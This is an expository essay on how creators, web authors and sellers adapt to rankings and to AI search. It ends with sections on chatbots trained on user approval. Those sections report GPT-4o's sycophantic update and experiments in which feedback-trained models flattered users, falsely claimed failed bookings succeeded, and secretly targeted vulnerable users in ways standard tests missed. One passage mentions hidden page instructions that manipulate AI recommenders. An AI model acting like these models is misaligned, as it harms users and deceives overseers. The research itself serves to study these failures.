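Winning is still worth only 1, and gaming still raises engagement with less effort than quality does. Creators therefore keep gaming and offset that effort by putting less into quality.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But the last column weakens this argument. When gaming takes no effort, users see five times as much quality as when the effort required is set to 0.9, yet they are slightly worse off because they also see more gaming. Quality consumed is therefore a poor measure of how much users benefit if clickbait cancels out the gains.

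The result also depends on gaming costing creators less than quality. If γ exceeds 1 in the same formulas, creators stop gaming completely, because improving the content now raises engagement at a lower cost. Average quality then returns to 0.67 and the user's utility rises to 1.17. The theorem is therefore an argument only against enforcement too mild to make clickbait cost more than good work.

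### Creators who can specialise

Jagadeesan and colleagues let creators choose a genre and leave out gaming. Suppose one user cares only about comedy and another only about drama. A film's cost is its magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared scores, raised to a power β. A film that scores 1 for comedy and 0 for drama costs 1. A film that scores 1 for both has a magnitude of √2, so it costs 1.41 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 4 if β is 4.

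When β is below 2, one film for both users is cheaper than two separate films, and an equilibrium exists in which every creator makes the same mixture of genres. Above 2, specialising is cheaper, and creators make different kinds of film. The threshold rises as users' tastes become more similar, because one film can then please both more easily. It does not depend on the number of creators.

Specialisation can also weaken the arms race. If all creators work in the same genre, competition reduces their expected profit to zero, as in the two-creator example. If they spread out across genres, each has fewer direct rivals and can make a profit. This may be good for creators, but it also lets them keep their audience with less effort.

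### Prizes, entrants and borrowed material

*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) also studies quality without gaming, but varies how the platform divides a fixed reward. With three creators and a cost equal to quality, each creator's quality averages 1/3 whether the winner takes the whole reward or the top two split it equally. The best of the three items averages 0.60 when the winner takes everything, but only 0.45 when two share. A platform that shows each user one item would therefore prefer the single prize, while one that needs many decent items might not.

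When more creators compete for the same prize, each invests less. With ten creators and a single prize, each creator's quality averages 0.1, and the best item averages 0.53, compared with 0.67 when there are two creators. Zhu and colleagues show that if existing creators keep choosing quality as they did before and the platform does not increase the prizes, a newcomer with the same costs cannot profit by entering. They also show that a platform can raise quality by charging an entry fee and adding the money to the prizes.

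The fee would probably work less well under engagement ranking. In the two-creator example, doubling the prize would double the average quality, but creators would increase gaming by the same amount and the user's utility would still be 0.

A proportional reward, in which a creator with 60% of the total quality gets 60% of the money, stops the outbidding. With two creators, a prize of 1 and a cost equal to quality, both settle at a quality of 0.25. Neither gains by moving to 0.26, which costs 0.01 and raises a creator's share by only 0.0098. If the highest quality took the whole prize, the same step would raise her share from half to everything. But average quality is 0.25 under the proportional reward, compared with 0.5 under winner-take-all. Entry is also easier, because a newcomer can profit from a small amount of work even if quality costs her almost twice as much as it costs the other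 two.

Proportional rewards may not be stable if creators can use each other's work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators who write with AI tools that draw on what others have published, so one creator's effort improves everyone's content. A creator may then work less and rely on her rivals, who may cut back too because their work helps a competitor. The paper shows that with these spillovers, both winner-takes-all and proportional rewards can fail to have an equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one choice.

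One proposal is to give each creator a share of attention equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the quality of her own content. A rival's success then doesn't reduce her share, and there is always an equilibrium that every creator likes at least as much as any other equilibrium. The platform must be willing to leave some attention unallocated or fill the gap with something else. It also has to know who benefits from whose work, and finding the best set of maximum shares is computationally hard in general.

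### When creators learn their way to an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a poor prediction of what creators will do if they never reach it. *PPA-Game* (2024) points out that most research on competing creators studies the properties of equilibria and overlooks how creators would reach them. In the outbidding example, creators who always respond to their rival's latest work never reach an equilibrium.

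Convergence is more likely if exposure changes gradually with a creator's score. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024) studies rankings that give exposure in proportion to a function of each score. If this function is concave, so that each further improvement in the score adds no more than the last, any no-regret learning method converges. The guarantee holds even if creators use different methods, but it does not cover a platform that shows only the top item.

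*On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) proposes stabilising competition by adding a small number of fixed documents that compete with the creators' own, without replacing the ranking rule.

Creators can settle into a stable pattern that serves users badly. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) simulated five creators who make a small random change to their content and keep it if it doesn't reduce their reward. There were also five users, one in the centre of a map of tastes and one in each of four directions. Users would have been best off with one creator each, and this was also the equilibrium. Instead, two creators stayed in the centre, two served one outer user each, and the fifth settled between the remaining two outer users without satisfying either.

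The creators in the centre were stuck because a small move outwards lost more of the central user's attention than it gained elsewhere. Only a large move would have improved their position. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, the creators spread out and served the neglected users.

### Field experiments on creators

Yao and colleagues tested a related method for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. They assigned 3% of creators and 3% of users to a test group, and the same proportions to a control group. Users saw videos only from creators in their own group. Unlike the earlier experiments on YouTube and X, this design can therefore measure the effects of changes in what creators make.

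In the test group, the platform showed new videos more widely to types of users whose satisfaction had been falling. Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the average number of topics each user watched rose by 0.71%. Daily activity rose by 0.17% among creators with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. Among the more popular creators, the change in daily activity went from −0.2% in the first week to 0.48% in the third.

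Yao and colleagues take the results as evidence that many creators made videos for neglected audiences. But the method also changed who saw each video, which could have increased likes and variety even if the videos stayed the same. The weekly trend suggests that creators were starting to respond, but it measures how many creators were active, not what they made.

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct test of how attention affects creators. Facebook picked 2% of professional creators at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19% more, or about one extra post for every 500. Posting rose by about 1.5% in a more responsive group of creators and by 0.11% in a less responsive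 one, and the second figure was not distinguishable from 0.

This response is surprisingly small if likes motivate creators. However, the extra attention did not depend on what they posted, so it gave them no new reason to change their content. A ranking that rewards provocative posts does give them such a reason, and we cannot infer from this experiment how strongly they would react to it.

LinkedIn also adjusted its ranking to encourage people to post. In *Feedback Shaping*, Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019) found that members who received more likes, comments and shares were more likely to post again, though each additional response mattered less than the one before. The company then gave more weight to posts by members who, according to its model, would post more if they got feedback. Tu and colleagues report that this significantly increased posting without making the feed worse for readers.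 The model was based on ordinary usage data, and they warn that unobserved factors could affect both feedback and posting.

These experiments show that platforms can influence how much creators post, at least slightly. None of them measured clickbait, and the theory's prediction about how creators divide their effort between quality and gaming remains untested.

### What a platform gains by anticipating creators

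In all of these games, the platform sets the ranking before creators respond, so to choose well it has to compare the content that each ranking would eventually produce. Testing rankings on existing content can be badly misleading.

The two-creator example is an extreme case because engagement ranking and quality ranking put the two items in the same order, whichever ranking the creators have adapted to. If the platform switched rankings for a test group of users, it would find no difference and might conclude that the choice of metric didn't matter. The difference of a + 2/3 in users' utility appears only once the creators respond.

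A platform that cares only about engagement would still choose engagement ranking in that example, since it produces 4/3 + a instead of 2/3. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the platform's best choice can change when users differ in how much gaming they tolerate. Suppose that a is 1, there are two creators, and gaming takes them no effort. Half of the users leave if there is any gaming, and the other half lose 2 points for each unit of it.

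Under engagement ranking, each creator picks one half of the audience at random. Content for the strict half has no gaming and a quality between 0 and 0.5. Content for the tolerant half has as much gaming as those users will accept and a quality between 0 and 0.25. The creators often serve different halves, so they compete less and invest less. When both aim at the tolerant half, strict users find nothing acceptable. Engagement averages about 0.41 per user, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking, where both creators make content that suits everyone.

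So a company could get less engagement by trying to maximise it than by ignoring it. We don't know whether real audiences are divided like this, and the proof relies on a specially chosen spread of tolerances. A more general reason to avoid engagement ranking is competition from other platforms. Users whose utility is 0 are no better off than if they left, so a rival service that offered them anything more could attract them.

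The platform can also keep its engagement metric but reduce the weight of whatever is easiest to game. If a unit of gaming takes γ units of effort and adds w points to the score, a creator spends γ/w units of effort per point by gaming and 1 per point by improving quality. Gaming stops being worthwhile once w is less than γ. For example, if gaming takes a tenth as much effort as quality, it must count for less than a tenth as much, and if it takes no effort, it must not count at all.

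Real signals don't cleanly separate quality from clickbait, since a comment may reflect either quality or provocation. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) recommends judging each signal by how well it reflects what users value, how easily creators can manipulate it, and how noisy it is. These criteria can conflict, since the signals that best reflect value may be harder to estimate accurately. Rival creators' efforts to raise a signal may also cancel out, leaving the ranking unchanged.

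No platform can rank purely by quality, because quality is often impossible to observe. Immorlica and colleagues suggest approximating such a ranking by asking some users what they thought of the content. Few users would answer, so the ratings would be noisy, especially for small creators. If the answers affected exposure, creators would also have a reason to influence them.

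## Web authors who write for search engines and AI readers

Creators try to influence whatever determines their exposure, and search engines have faced this problem since the 1990s. Because quality is hard to observe, an engine relies on signals such as how often a page uses the words in the query and how many other pages link to it. Authors work out which signals matter and imitate them, and engineers then change which signals the engine uses.

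Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means changing pages to raise their ranking. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, distinguish black-hat SEO, such as spam, from white-hat SEO, which is legitimate editing. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) defines white-hat edits as those that neither degrade a page nor harm search more generally. This definition is hard to apply because individually harmless edits can make search worse when many authors make them.

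In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a search engine that scored pages partly by the links pointing to them. Spammers responded by creating links to their own pages. In 2004 Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, which starts from reputable sites that people have checked by hand and passes trust along their links. The checking takes labour, and a good new site scores badly until a trusted one links to it.

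Older ranking formulas also raised a page's score when it repeated the words in the query, so authors stuffed their pages with those words. By 2006 Ntoulas and colleagues had shown how to detect spam from the text itself, for example from its share of very common words such as "the". Stuffing also makes repeated query words a less reliable sign of a page's subject, since they may instead reflect the author's wish to rank highly. These dates are for published research. Commercial engines keep their search logs private, which makes their own contests with spammers harder to study.

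### The student competitions

Even with those logs, it would be hard to tell which edits were responses to a ranking. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, therefore ran competitions among 52 students on an information retrieval course. The competitions covered 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, and entered a plain text of up to 150 words for each.

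The competition lasted eight rounds. After each one, students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts and could revise their own. They did not know the ranking formula, which combined 25 measurements of the text, including how much of the query a page contained and how varied its words were. Students who ranked high earned extra credit in the exam.

Raifer and colleagues looked at pages that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. On most of the measurements shown, these pages moved steadily towards the level of earlier winners, whether they started above or below it. The winners' levels stayed fairly constant, even though different students often wrote the winning pages. Most students could hold first place for no more than three rounds, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24 matches.

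This comparison leaves out pages that never won, so it is better evidence about what successful authors did than about authors in general. The pages also could not become identical, because the rules ranked exact copies last.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which of the previous round's losers would win next. It used only the changes each author had made, such as adding words from the last winner's page, and had no access to the ranking rule. In rounds with a new winner, it picked the right page about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random choice.

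### Why losers copy winners

Raifer and colleagues explain the copying with a model in which pages lie along a line from 0 to 1. One unknown point scores highest, and scores fall with distance from it in either direction. If a page at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the best point must be above 0.3. The loser should therefore move towards 0.6, but in small steps, because changes take effort and the best point might be just above 0.3. The winner has no reason to move. The students in the competition behaved as if its ranking worked this way, although it did not have this simple shape.

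The students also responded when the organisers changed the rules. At first, most made few changes to the relevant sample page they were given. From the second round, the ranking favoured pages that differed from the sample, and students began to add noise and irrelevant material. In the fifth round, the organisers increased the rewards for high rankings. Keyword stuffing, which had mostly been declining, then rose again, even though the organisers could demote stuffed pages.

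The share of relevant pages fell during the competition, which Raifer and colleagues attribute to search engine optimization. But the students had started with a page known to be relevant, and the new rule rewarded them for moving away from it. Part of the fall therefore comes from the experiment's design.

Kurland and Tennenholtz describe a later set of competitions that tested copying more directly. The researchers, Goren and colleagues, put a page of their choice in first place and watched how students reacted:

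- When the top page covered only one aspect of the query, other pages shifted towards that aspect.
- When it contained the query's words but was not relevant, fewer and fewer relevant pages remained.
- When it was short, students shortened their own pages.
- When it was relevant but did not use the query's words, fewer pages used them.

A ranking error can spread because authors treat the top page as evidence of what the engine ranks highly. Someone who gets a false or hateful page into first place could influence other authors as well as readers.

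There is some evidence that authors on the real web copy highly ranked pages. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that pages that rose to first place for a query had become more like the pages that previously ranked highly. Kurland and Tennenholtz note that something other than the ranking could have caused this, such as a change in the subject itself.

### How ranking by relevance can narrow the web

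Search engines traditionally put the page most likely to be relevant first. This works well for a fixed collection of pages, but *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat et al., 2017) proves that another ranking method can serve users better when authors change their pages in response to the ranking.

For example, suppose that 80 people search for bicycle repairs and 20 for unicycle repairs. Two authors can each write about bicycles only or about both. A page about one topic is worth 1 point to a searcher who wants that topic, and a page about both is worth 0.9 points to any of the searchers. Each author earns the points that her page gives to the searchers who see it ranked first, and equally relevant pages share first place.

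| What the authors cover | First author | Second author | All searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cover bicycles only | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| First covers bicycles only, second covers both topics | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Both cover both topics | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Each author earns more by dropping the topic of unicycles, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, each earns 40 instead of 45, and readers can no longer find out how to repair one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

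One remedy is for the engine to randomise the order of two similarly relevant pages when the less relevant one covers more topics. If it puts the broader page first half the time, an author whose rival writes only about bicycles earns 54 points by covering both topics and 40 by copying her rival. If her rival covers both, she earns 45 by doing the same and 40 by specialising. Both authors then keep covering unicycles, and searchers get 90 points instead of 80. But when each page can cover only one topic and authors write equally well about every topic, ranking by relevance is still best in this model.

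### When language models do the editing

Software can now make these edits faster than students can. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes an early example, a bot that competed against students in live competitions. The bot replaced a passage on one page with a passage from another page, choosing the swap for its likely effect on the ranking and for how well the new text fitted. Kurland and Tennenholtz report that the bot's pages ranked higher on average than the students' and that judges considered the bot's pages high in quality.

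In *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), students revised a single page to rank well for several queries at once, and in some competitions the organisers encouraged them to use tools such as GPT. Students found it harder to improve their rankings when the engine used a neural network than when it used a leading system built on hand-chosen measurements. The paper also proves that competition over several queries may have no equilibrium. An edit that helps a page on one query can hurt it on another.

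*CSP* (2025) introduces a simulator in which language models can compete in place of students. Each model revises its page, sees the new ranking and its rivals' pages, and revises again. Researchers can run many more competitions this way, but the results may not apply to people, who tire, misread rankings and care about what their pages say.

By 2026, researchers had built systems that learn how to edit pages for AI readers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes systems that replace fixed editing rules with learned rules or a memory of earlier strategies. Some studies report large gains, but their tests generally start with a fixed set of pages already given to the AI reader.

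### How being cited differs from being ranked

A search engine returns a list of pages, and a page's place in the list largely determines how many people see it. An AI search system writes an answer and may cite a few of the pages it used. It can cite a page only if it searches the web, retrieves the page and uses it, so an author may do well at one step and still fail at another.

Martinez expresses a page's chance of being cited as the product of three probabilities. In one study he reviews, ChatGPT searched the web in only 42.2% of runs. If it retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches and cites it half the time when it does, the overall chance of a citation is 0.422 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 2.1%. An edit that raises the citation rate to 60% but lowers the retrieval rate to 8% would reduce the overall chance to about 2.0%.

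In SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included the retrieval step, editing only the main text of pages reduced their final citations by about 6%.

High rankings do not guarantee citations either. In one audit in the survey, 53% of the sites cited by Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers that appear above its search results, were not among the top ten ordinary results. The cited pages also changed more over two months, with 18% overlapping with the original set, compared with 45% for ordinary results. Authors who try to learn from past citations therefore get a much noisier signal than the students did.

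A citation may not bring readers, and few studies measure visits. On one website, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners edited some pages for AI systems, but visits to the unedited pages had already risen 3.5-fold. After adjusting for that rise, the researchers estimated that the edits increased visits by 82%. Repeating the analysis with a false, earlier date for the edits weakened confidence in this estimate, and Martinez calls the effect suggestive.

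### What happens when every author optimises

Aggarwal and colleagues made the best-known claim in this field, that editing a page can raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. They gave a language model five pages per question and edited one of them. Adding quotations raised the edited page's average share of the answer, weighted toward words near the beginning, from 19.3% to 27.2%.

The five pages' shares always add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added references, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115% and the first-ranked page's share fell by 30%.

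*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such edits with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, on subjects from news to video games, and measured how much earlier the AI system cited a page after an edit. Most methods had little effect, and according to Martinez only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the material given to the AI system worked much better, so ordinary SEO still matters.

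Puerto and colleagues also varied how many authors used a method, and the average gain shrank as more did. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because the pages cannot all move up in the ranking. The experiment shows that the gains cancel out, but it does not measure the time or money authors spend pursuing them.

That spending can turn the contest into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each author would give up 3 percentage points of visibility to avoid having to add quotations. If only one author adds them, she gains about 8 points, for a net benefit of about 5. If all five add them, they still share 100% of the visibility, and each is on average the equivalent of 3 points worse off. Yet no author wants to be the only one to stop. Readers might still benefit if the quotations are accurate and useful, but they lose if authors invent them.

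Some authors go further and hide instructions to the AI system in their pages. Martinez reports that similar manipulation raised the rate at which an AI system recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. He also describes how Hu, in 2025, modeled such attacks as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and looked for conditions under which rivals would hold back. Experiments provide good evidence that authors' efforts interfere with each other, but no study in the survey establishes that all authors on the open web have ended up worse off.

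### Do publishers' revisions ever settle?

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether publishers competing for citations eventually stop revising their documents. In its model, each document is a point in a space of possible content. The AI system's answer is an average of the documents closest to the question, mixed with the system's existing knowledge. Publishers want citations, but they also want to stay close to what they originally wanted to write.

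In this model, publishers move towards an answer that moves with them because it is partly made from their documents, whereas in a ranking they move towards a fixed query. The study assumes that publishers act one at a time and that each makes any change that improves her position, even if a better one is available.

Whether this process settles depends on how the system divides citations. The table shows the share a document would get under three rules if it were 0.1 from the answer and four rivals were each 0.3 away. The middle rule, softmax, turns distances into shares smoothly and has a setting for how strongly it favours the closest document. The softmax share in the table uses the setting from the study's main simulations.

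| Rule | Closest document's share | Does revision settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100% | Rarely in simulations, and some games have no stable set of documents |
| Softmax | 23% | In every simulation that used all documents, but not always if the rule strongly favours the closest |
| Linear | 24% | Always if the answer uses all documents, but not always if it uses only some |

Under winner-takes-all, a tiny revision can transfer the whole reward, as in the outbidding cycle between two creators. The linear rule starts with equal shares and adjusts each publisher's share in proportion to how much closer or further her document is than her rivals' on average. Dekel and colleagues prove that when the answer uses every document, any gain a publisher makes from a revision raises a single shared quantity by exactly the same amount. That quantity has an upper limit, so publishers who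 ignore gains below some small threshold must stop after a finite number of revisions.

The proof depends on using every document, but AI search systems on the open web retrieve only a few, so a small edit can still decide whether a document is used at all. The paper gives an example in which revisions under the linear rule continue indefinitely when only some documents are retrieved.

In the simulations, winner-takes-all usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the stable rules did, so settling is not always good for users. Publishers did worse under winner-takes-all because they moved further from their original content. When the system relied entirely on publishers' documents, however, winner-takes-all made the answers less relevant. The main simulations had five publishers and only two dimensions of content, and an average of points is a very simple substitute for a language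 model, so the results are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what real publishers will do.

### Etsy listings after ChatGPT

An AI shopping agent may choose a product itself or recommend one, which gives sellers a reason to write for it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) looked for signs of this on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. The paper defines a "mecha-nudge" as a change in how choices are presented, deliberate or not, that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people.

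The University of Chicago researchers collected more than six million listings, including 1.06 million from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They asked GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for ChatGPT, to select or pass on each product, and balanced the data so that both decisions were equally common. For each period, they trained one model to predict the decision with the listing's text and another without it. The difference between the two shows how much the text helps predict the decision.

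They measured in bits how much a listing's text helps a model predict each decision. Without the text, the model gives either decision a probability of 50%. If the text raises the probability of the actual decision to 90%, the listing has supplied log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. The average can be at most 1 bit, which is reached when the text makes every decision certain.

Listings from before ChatGPT supplied an average of 0.645 bits of information about the agent's choice. Later listings supplied 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. This is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the agent's actual choice from 78% to 86%. The agent's choices became more predictable, but not necessarily more favourable to sellers. The words "scarce" and "junk" both made choices more predictable, but "junk" did so by making a rejection easier to foresee.

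In a survey using the same sample of listings, human readers showed no similar change. The information available to them fell by 0.015 bits, which was not statistically significant.

The increase came in two stages. It jumped just after ChatGPT's release, faded, and began to climb again after October 2024, when ChatGPT Search let the system read current listings. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes this as the market adapting twice. The second stage fits that account better than the first. The original ChatGPT could not browse Etsy, so rewriting a listing in early 2023 would not have affected its recommendations at the time.

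Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Increase in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original comparison | 0.143 |
| Products and sellers changed | Adjust for price, reviews, ratings and discounts | 0.117 |
| Sellers used AI to write listings | Have GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings | 0.018 |
| Product text changed in general | Repeat the analysis on drug descriptions | About 0 |

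The rewriting test gives persuasive evidence about style, but it kept the facts in each listing the same. A seller who asks a chatbot for help might also add details she would otherwise have left out. A commercial detector classified fewer than 4% of the later listings as mostly written by AI, which suggests that such help was uncommon, if the detector is reliable. Drug descriptions follow standard templates, so they would probably not reveal a broader change in how people write advertisements.

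The data also come from a November 2025 snapshot, so older listings appear only if they were still online. Listings that lasted for years may differ from those that sellers removed, and adjusting for price and reviews only partly corrects for this.

The effect was above average for electronics and indistinguishable from zero for art, collectibles, books and music. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that buyers in these last categories are sensitive to the use of AI, so sellers use it less. These listings may also depend more on images or on the names of artists and authors, which sellers have less freedom to change.

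Sellers may be writing for AI agents, copying successful competitors, or using a chatbot to guess what human buyers want. Copying would be enough to spread a change that only a few sellers had made on purpose, as it did among the students. The study cannot distinguish these motives, and Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

They also looked at whether the change was associated with sales, using the number of reviews as a rough measure. Among later listings that the agent would select, each additional bit was associated with 81.9% more reviews, or 15.5% more after adjusting for the seller and the listing's age. Much of the original difference therefore probably reflects which sellers wrote the listings and how long the listings had been online. Reviews do not record how a buyer found the product, so it is unclear how many of these sales came through an AI agent.

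## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Etsy sellers may be rewriting their listings to suit an AI system. A chatbot can also adapt to its users, because developers can train it on users' ratings. ChatGPT, for example, lets people rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The main risk of training on such ratings is sycophancy, which is unwarranted flattery or agreement.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

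### How approval becomes training data

OpenAI builds an update in several steps:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text.
2. They train it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models.
3. They give the model prompts, and it writes responses. Several reward signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like it.
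4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Once the update is public, users rate the chatbot's responses, and the company can use those ratings to train the next version. This is ordinary retraining with user approval as part of the target metric.

People can rate only the responses they have seen, but the third step needs scores for new ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common solution is to train a preference model on human judgments to predict which responses people will prefer. OpenAI did not describe how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores.

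A rating can reward harm even when the user is sincere. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. People tend to like responses that support what they already think, and they often rate a conversation before they have seen the consequences of the advice. They may also not know what the chatbot has done, for example if it tells them that a failed booking went through. A few people may reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

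### What changed in the April update

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Suppose, for example, that a candid response scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

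| Weight of user ratings | Candid response | Flattering response | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | candour |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | candour |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | flattery |

The candid response loses its lead when user ratings make up a third of the total weight. If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight of user ratings, either one alone leaves the candid response ahead, but the two together do not. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so we don't know whether the update crossed a threshold like this.

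OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic and included the new reward signal, but OpenAI has not established that the signal was the cause. It said that each change may have played a part and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. To separate the causes, it would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and it describes no such test in either account. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

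In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that shares OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But in its shorter account, OpenAI describes these ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, so the new element may have been a separate reward for approval rather than the use of ratings itself.

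### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety and had experts talk to it. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call".

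The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up ratings, which the new training was meant to increase. A model that had learned to earn those ratings by flattering people would have done well on the test. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged a proposed fix to its ranking by the engagement metric that the fix was meant to make less important.

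OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, staff had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They stopped the feedback loop before users' ratings of the update could shape another version.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to experts' impressions, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update. In the shorter account, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to let users choose from several default personalities. These promises date from May 2025 or earlier and are not evidence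 of how well the company has kept them.

### Training on nothing but approval

Williams and colleagues had tested a purer form of such training the year before. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had also studied how recommenders can gain by changing their users' tastes. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its responses from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers then retrained the model, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. They repeated this with new conversations until ratings stopped rising.

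There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encouragement | Encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
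| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one case, a simulated pharmacist was considering selling her employer's medicines to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock levels so nobody would notice.

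These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the original model almost never behaved like this outside the conversations about trying something harmful, and the training method found new behaviour only through random variation in the responses. But a response slightly more encouraging than usual was enough to start the process. If it got a high rating, the next version produced more responses like it, and the most encouraging of those became the new examples. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

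### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Because not everyone in a therapy-style chat wants encouragement to do harm, Williams and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with a mix of vulnerable users, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and other users, who did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

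The model could tell vulnerable users from others because each conversation began with notes about the user, like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Harmful encouragement earned high ratings when the notes mentioned gullibility and low ratings when they mentioned independence, so the model learned to vary its behaviour with the notes, although nobody had told it to target anyone.

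The model also learned to target vulnerable users from an arbitrary clue, that they liked red while other users liked blue. It learned this even faster than when the clue was the word "gullible", which Williams and colleagues suggest may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. They also removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model then struggled in conversations with one exchange but succeeded in those with two. When the openings were identical, the model could learn about users only from their replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

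Half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, so the tests do not show that a model could find a 2% minority from faint clues. Simple arithmetic suggests that this would be much harder. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. A model that cannot tell users apart and encourages everyone would break even if half of them were vulnerable, but lose an average of 3.84 points per user if 2% were. A model with a reliable clue can encourage only the vulnerable users, so it gains 4 points from each of them and loses nothing on the others, however rare vulnerable users are.

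Much of the danger therefore comes from the model's access to personal information about its users. Paid raters can also reward bad responses, but a model usually has no information about the particular rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

Targeting also makes the behaviour harder to find. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when all users were vulnerable. When only 2% were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Reading a sample of conversations might not help much either. If 2% of users are vulnerable, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include none with a vulnerable user.

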